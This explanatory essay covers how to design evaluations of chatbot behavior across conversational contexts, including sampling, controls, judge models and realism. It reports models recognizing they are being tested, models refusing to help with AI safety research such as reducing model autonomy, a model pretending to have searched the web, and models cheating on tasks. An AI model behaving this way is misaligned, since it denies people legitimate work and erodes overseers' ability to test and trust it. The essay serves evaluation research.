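An evaluator can choose contexts that fit the claim being tested, measure how much the model's answers vary between them, and publish that variation alongside the average. Leaving out the earlier conversation doesn't avoid the problem, because an empty chat is also a context.

### Choosing contexts that fit the claim

An evaluator has to start with the claim being tested, because the rest of the design depends on it. For example, to test the claim that a chatbot expresses reluctance to be shut down in fewer than 10% of its answers, an evaluator has to specify the model version, the system prompt, the questions and the kind of conversations that the 10% refers to. If the claim is only about how often users would get such an answer, a realistic sample of conversations is enough. The evaluator needs controls when the claim is about a cause,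 such as that emotional conversations make the answer more common.

Conversations differ by task, so it makes sense to sample each type separately and weight the results by how common that type is. Suppose a model expresses reluctance in 20% of answers after coding, writing and factual questions, and in 60% after personal conversations. In a sample with equal numbers of all four types, the average is 30%. If personal conversations make up only 5% of use, the rate in actual use is 22%. A simple random sample of 60 conversations would contain about three personal ones, too few to measure how much they differ from the rest.

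An evaluation's results also depend on whether it samples messages, conversations or users. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic, so a conversation with 50 messages had 50 times as many chances to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Such a sample supports claims about messages better than claims about users. A few heavy users can also make up much of a small collection. In Ding and colleagues' coding study, the three largest donors supplied 23% of the material analyzed.

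### Baselines and controls

The next step is to ask each question several times with no added context, which shows the model's default answer and how much its answers vary by chance. It helps to repeat questions after some of the real conversations too, because a conversation that leaves the model more evenly split between two answers makes its answers vary more.

Filler as long as the conversation shows how much of a shift comes from having a long text before the question. A stricter control is ordinary, readable text unrelated to the question, such as a product manual. If a product manual changes answers about shutdown as much as a conversation with a grieving user does, grief is probably not the cause.

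Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, as in the coding study, so that no answer influences the next. The transition to the question also needs care. Ding and colleagues introduced every probe by asking the model to set the coding task aside for a brief, unrelated question. Users rarely announce a change of subject, and the announcement might push a model back towards its default persona. The filler condition included the same announcement, so it can't have created the gap between the two conditions by itself, but it may have made the gap smaller than it would be in ordinary use.

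Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation also removes the effect of question order. An evaluator who asks several questions in one conversation to save money should shuffle the questions. Answer options and labels need shuffling either way, because option order alone changed many of the scores Sandhan and colleagues collected.

Shuffling the answer options spreads a model's preference for one position evenly across them but doesn't remove it. A model that always picks the second of two options would score about 50%, which looks like a moderate attitude. Publishing how often the model chose each position would expose this.

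### A design with 10,000 calls

The following design estimates how often a chatbot expresses reluctance to be shut down. It uses 80 questions, half of them reverse-scored, and 60 real conversations, 15 each about coding, writing, factual questions and personal advice. Each call consists of one question and one answer.

| Step | Contexts | Questions | Repetitions | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 1 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
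| Real conversations | 60 | 80 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Filler of matching length | 15 | 80 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Unrelated text of matching length | 15 | 80 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Second test of the five worst conversations | 5 | 80 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | | 10,000 |

The second test is necessary because the worst result is partly due to chance. Suppose the true rate is 30% after every conversation. If each rate is estimated from 80 answers, the estimates will have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the highest of 60 estimates will typically be 10 to 12 points too high. Without a second test, the evaluator would report a rate of about 41% for the worst conversation, even though no conversation had any effect.

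The spread needs a similar correction. If the 60 averages have a standard deviation of 9.4 points and chance accounts for 5, the standard deviation due to the conversations is about √(9.4² − 5²), or 8 points. The published result would include the weighted average with its margin of error, this corrected spread, the rate for each type of task, and the rates from the second test of the worst conversations. Where privacy allows, it should also include the text of those conversations, so other researchers can look for what the conversations have in common.

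Long contexts account for most of the computation. If the real conversations average 10,000 tokens, the model has to read 48 million tokens for that step, unless the software can process each conversation once and reuse the result for all 80 questions. Generating new conversations for every question would take even more computation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this by generating 36 long dialogues per model and placing the same dialogue excerpts before every test question.

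### What to give up when the budget is fixed

With a fixed number of calls, more contexts mean fewer questions. Suppose the rate of reluctance has a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 8 points between contexts, and the remaining variation in single answers has a standard deviation of 40 points. If the evaluator asks I questions once in each of J contexts, the margin of error for the overall rate is about:

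1.96 × √(20² / I + 8² / J + 40² / (I × J))

For 4,800 calls, this gives ±5.0 points with 80 questions and 60 contexts, ±4.5 with 240 questions and 20 contexts, and ±6.5 with 40 questions and 120 contexts. So an evaluator who only wants the average should use more questions and fewer contexts than the design above. An evaluator looking for rare triggers should use fewer questions and more contexts, but even 120 contexts are well short of the 299 needed for a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in 1% of conversations.

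Real conversations are the best evidence about ordinary use, but the users were replying to an older model. If the new model would have refused or asked a question, the user's next message no longer fits. Williams and colleagues therefore regenerated only the last reply in each conversation, and simulating several turns added little in their preliminary tests. Their method measures how a model responds to the user's actual request. To measure a stated attitude, an evaluator could replace that request with a probe.

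A simulated user can respond to the model, but it adds variation of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They used another model to simulate the users and tool output, and instructed it to look for misaligned behavior. This model sometimes changed a harmless task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. The tested models sometimes refused the new task, although they might have accepted the original.

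The results also depend on which model runs the simulated conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for one chosen behavior. In one check, the researchers secretly prompted a model to show increasing "pep" and compared it with the same model without that prompt. The two differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about 6 points when other models did.

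Privacy limits the use of real logs. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files. People may well save their most sensitive subjects for temporary chats, so the sample could lack some of the emotional conversations most likely to shift a persona. Ding and colleagues obtained written consent for each donated session and used software and some human checking to remove personal details. This is hard to do for millions of conversations.

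Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations such as WildChat to predict how often a model misbehaves, with some loss of accuracy. Across three GPT-5 models, predictions from WildChat differed from the real rates of misbehavior by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations.

Free-text answers also need a judge, which is usually another model. Gupta and colleagues report that, on 40 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

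Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when the behavior it checks for is rare. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 2.9% of all answers, and about two-thirds of those flags are false. In the UK AISI study, a judge model flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The contexts that score worst in any evaluation therefore need human review as well as a second test.

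Comparing models is harder when each writes its own side of the conversation, because their contexts soon differ. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reduced this difference by sending every model the same user messages, in two shuffled orders. Giving every model an identical transcript removes it, but most of the models then have to continue from replies that another model wrote. Identical transcripts are better for finding out which model reacts more to a given text, while letting each model write its own replies gives a better estimate of what its users will see.

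### What developers and institutes do now

Anthropic's main tool for this kind of testing is Petri. An "auditor" model acts as the user and simulates any tools, and judge models score the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reported results from 111 scenario descriptions, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Developers also publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

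| Evaluation | What varies | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Petri 2.0 | 181 scenarios, two auditors, three judges | Average score for each trait, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Bloom | Generated scenarios for one behavior | Share of conversations with a high score, with the standard deviation between three sets of 100 |
| UK AISI sabotage tests | Purpose of the research, task, threat of replacement, presence of a user | Rates for five sets of scenarios |
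| OpenAI's simulated deployment | Real conversations | Rate of each misbehavior, later checked against real use |
| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn attacks | Attacks and number of attempts | Whether the model avoids unsafe help in every attempt |
| Claude Opus 5, harmful requests | One turn or several, with or without the claude.ai system prompt | Differences between these settings |

Petri 2.0 gives each model 1,086 scores (181 scenarios × 2 auditors × 3 judges). The confidence interval around their average shows only how precise that average is. A model that is slightly deceptive in every scenario could have the same average as one that is severely deceptive in a few. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often users will see a behavior.

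The standard deviation in Bloom's main results has a similar limit. It measures how much the rate varies between sets of 100 conversations, which can be very little even if the scenarios within each set differ greatly. Gupta and colleagues examined those differences separately by running 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied most, partly because scores near either end of the scale have less room to vary.

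The UK AISI tests are closer to an experiment on context, because they change one feature of the scenario at a time. They found no sabotage in any of four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, generally because of the research's purpose. For example, they often declined to work on reducing models' autonomy.

In these tests, a rate can also depend on which attempts count. The simulating model could return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model refused or suspected a test. If the tested model mentions being tested in the first two of three attempts, the result is 0 when only the last attempt counts, 1 when any attempt counts, and two-thirds when the attempts are averaged. Souly and colleagues calculated the rate all three ways.

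OpenAI long relied on difficult prompts that had caused problems for earlier models. The GPT-6 Astra system card still includes such tests and states that their error rates are not representative of average use. The GPT-5.4 system card describes a different approach, replaying representative conversations. For Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

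The evidence that replaying works is encouraging but mixed. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half between models, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But over all 20 misbehaviors, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error involved a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

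The same study found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but results from one week's conversations could still be misleading about the next week's.

Both system cards give some information about variation. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than without any system prompt. Its card also describes the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews as among the most consistent of any Claude model tested. Those interviews were about the model's circumstances, so they are weaker evidence of what it would say after hours of debugging. For Astra, OpenAI's multi-turn attack test counts a model as successful only if it resists every attempt, rather than averaging the results. Nobody appears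 to report the worst case for ordinary conversations this way.

### The test setting is also a context

A model may answer differently if it recognizes a test, so realism matters in the setting as well as in the conversation. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

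Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it while answering. The classifier identified 99.93% of transcripts from a mathematics competition as evaluations, but GPT-5.2's reasoning on those problems never mentioned an alignment test. Its reasoning mentioned one in 26.8% of cases from scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may be unrealistic, such as when a tool returns obviously fake output, or the task itself may be unusual, since few users ask a model to retrain its own successor. Better simulation can fix the environment. Suspicion about the task matters less if the model would meet the same task in real use, because it would be equally suspicious there.

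Replaying real conversations can't make a personality questionnaire realistic. A request to rate "I worry a lot" from 1 to 5 looks like a test even after a real coding session, and users seldom ask anything similar. An evaluator could instead ask for something users do request, such as advice on whether to replace an old AI system, and score the attitude in the reply.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior have so far been modest.

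Attempts to make tests more realistic also suggest a modest effect on behavior. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages. Together, these reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3% in Claude models, but most models misbehaved about as often as before. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its transcripts then passed as real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the tested models cheated on their tasks about as often as before.

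But most of those transcripts were still distinguishable from real use, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Realism can also weaken a test. When Anthropic made opportunities for misbehavior less conspicuous, some models missed them, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean better behavior. Petri's third version has an optional component that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, as Anthropic explained when it transferred the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. This should make the environment more realistic, but it won't make an unusual task look normal.

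### When could a more stable model replace wider testing?

Developers can also try to make a model less sensitive to context, for instance by reminding it of its role during a long session or by using activation capping. If this reduced the standard deviation between contexts from 8 points to 2, an evaluator could use a sixteenth as many contexts without variation between them adding more to the margin of error. But the evaluator would have to test many contexts to establish that the standard deviation is 2 points, and do so again after any major change to the model.

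After such a test, a smaller set of contexts could be enough for a product with a fixed system prompt and a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about refunds. This would require the stabilizing method to run in every conversation and the wide test to include the behavior in question. A developer that releases a model's weights can't guarantee that the method will run, because anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

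Wider testing for rare triggers would still be needed after stabilizing a persona, since a method can reduce typical variation and still fail in one conversation in a million. Stabilization would also not be enough to change attitudes that depend little on the persona. Kumar and colleagues found that capping left their models' learned beliefs about users unchanged.

Consistency also doesn't make the answers right. An evaluator would have to test separately whether the model still adapts when the context gives it good reason to, for instance when a user is in crisis.
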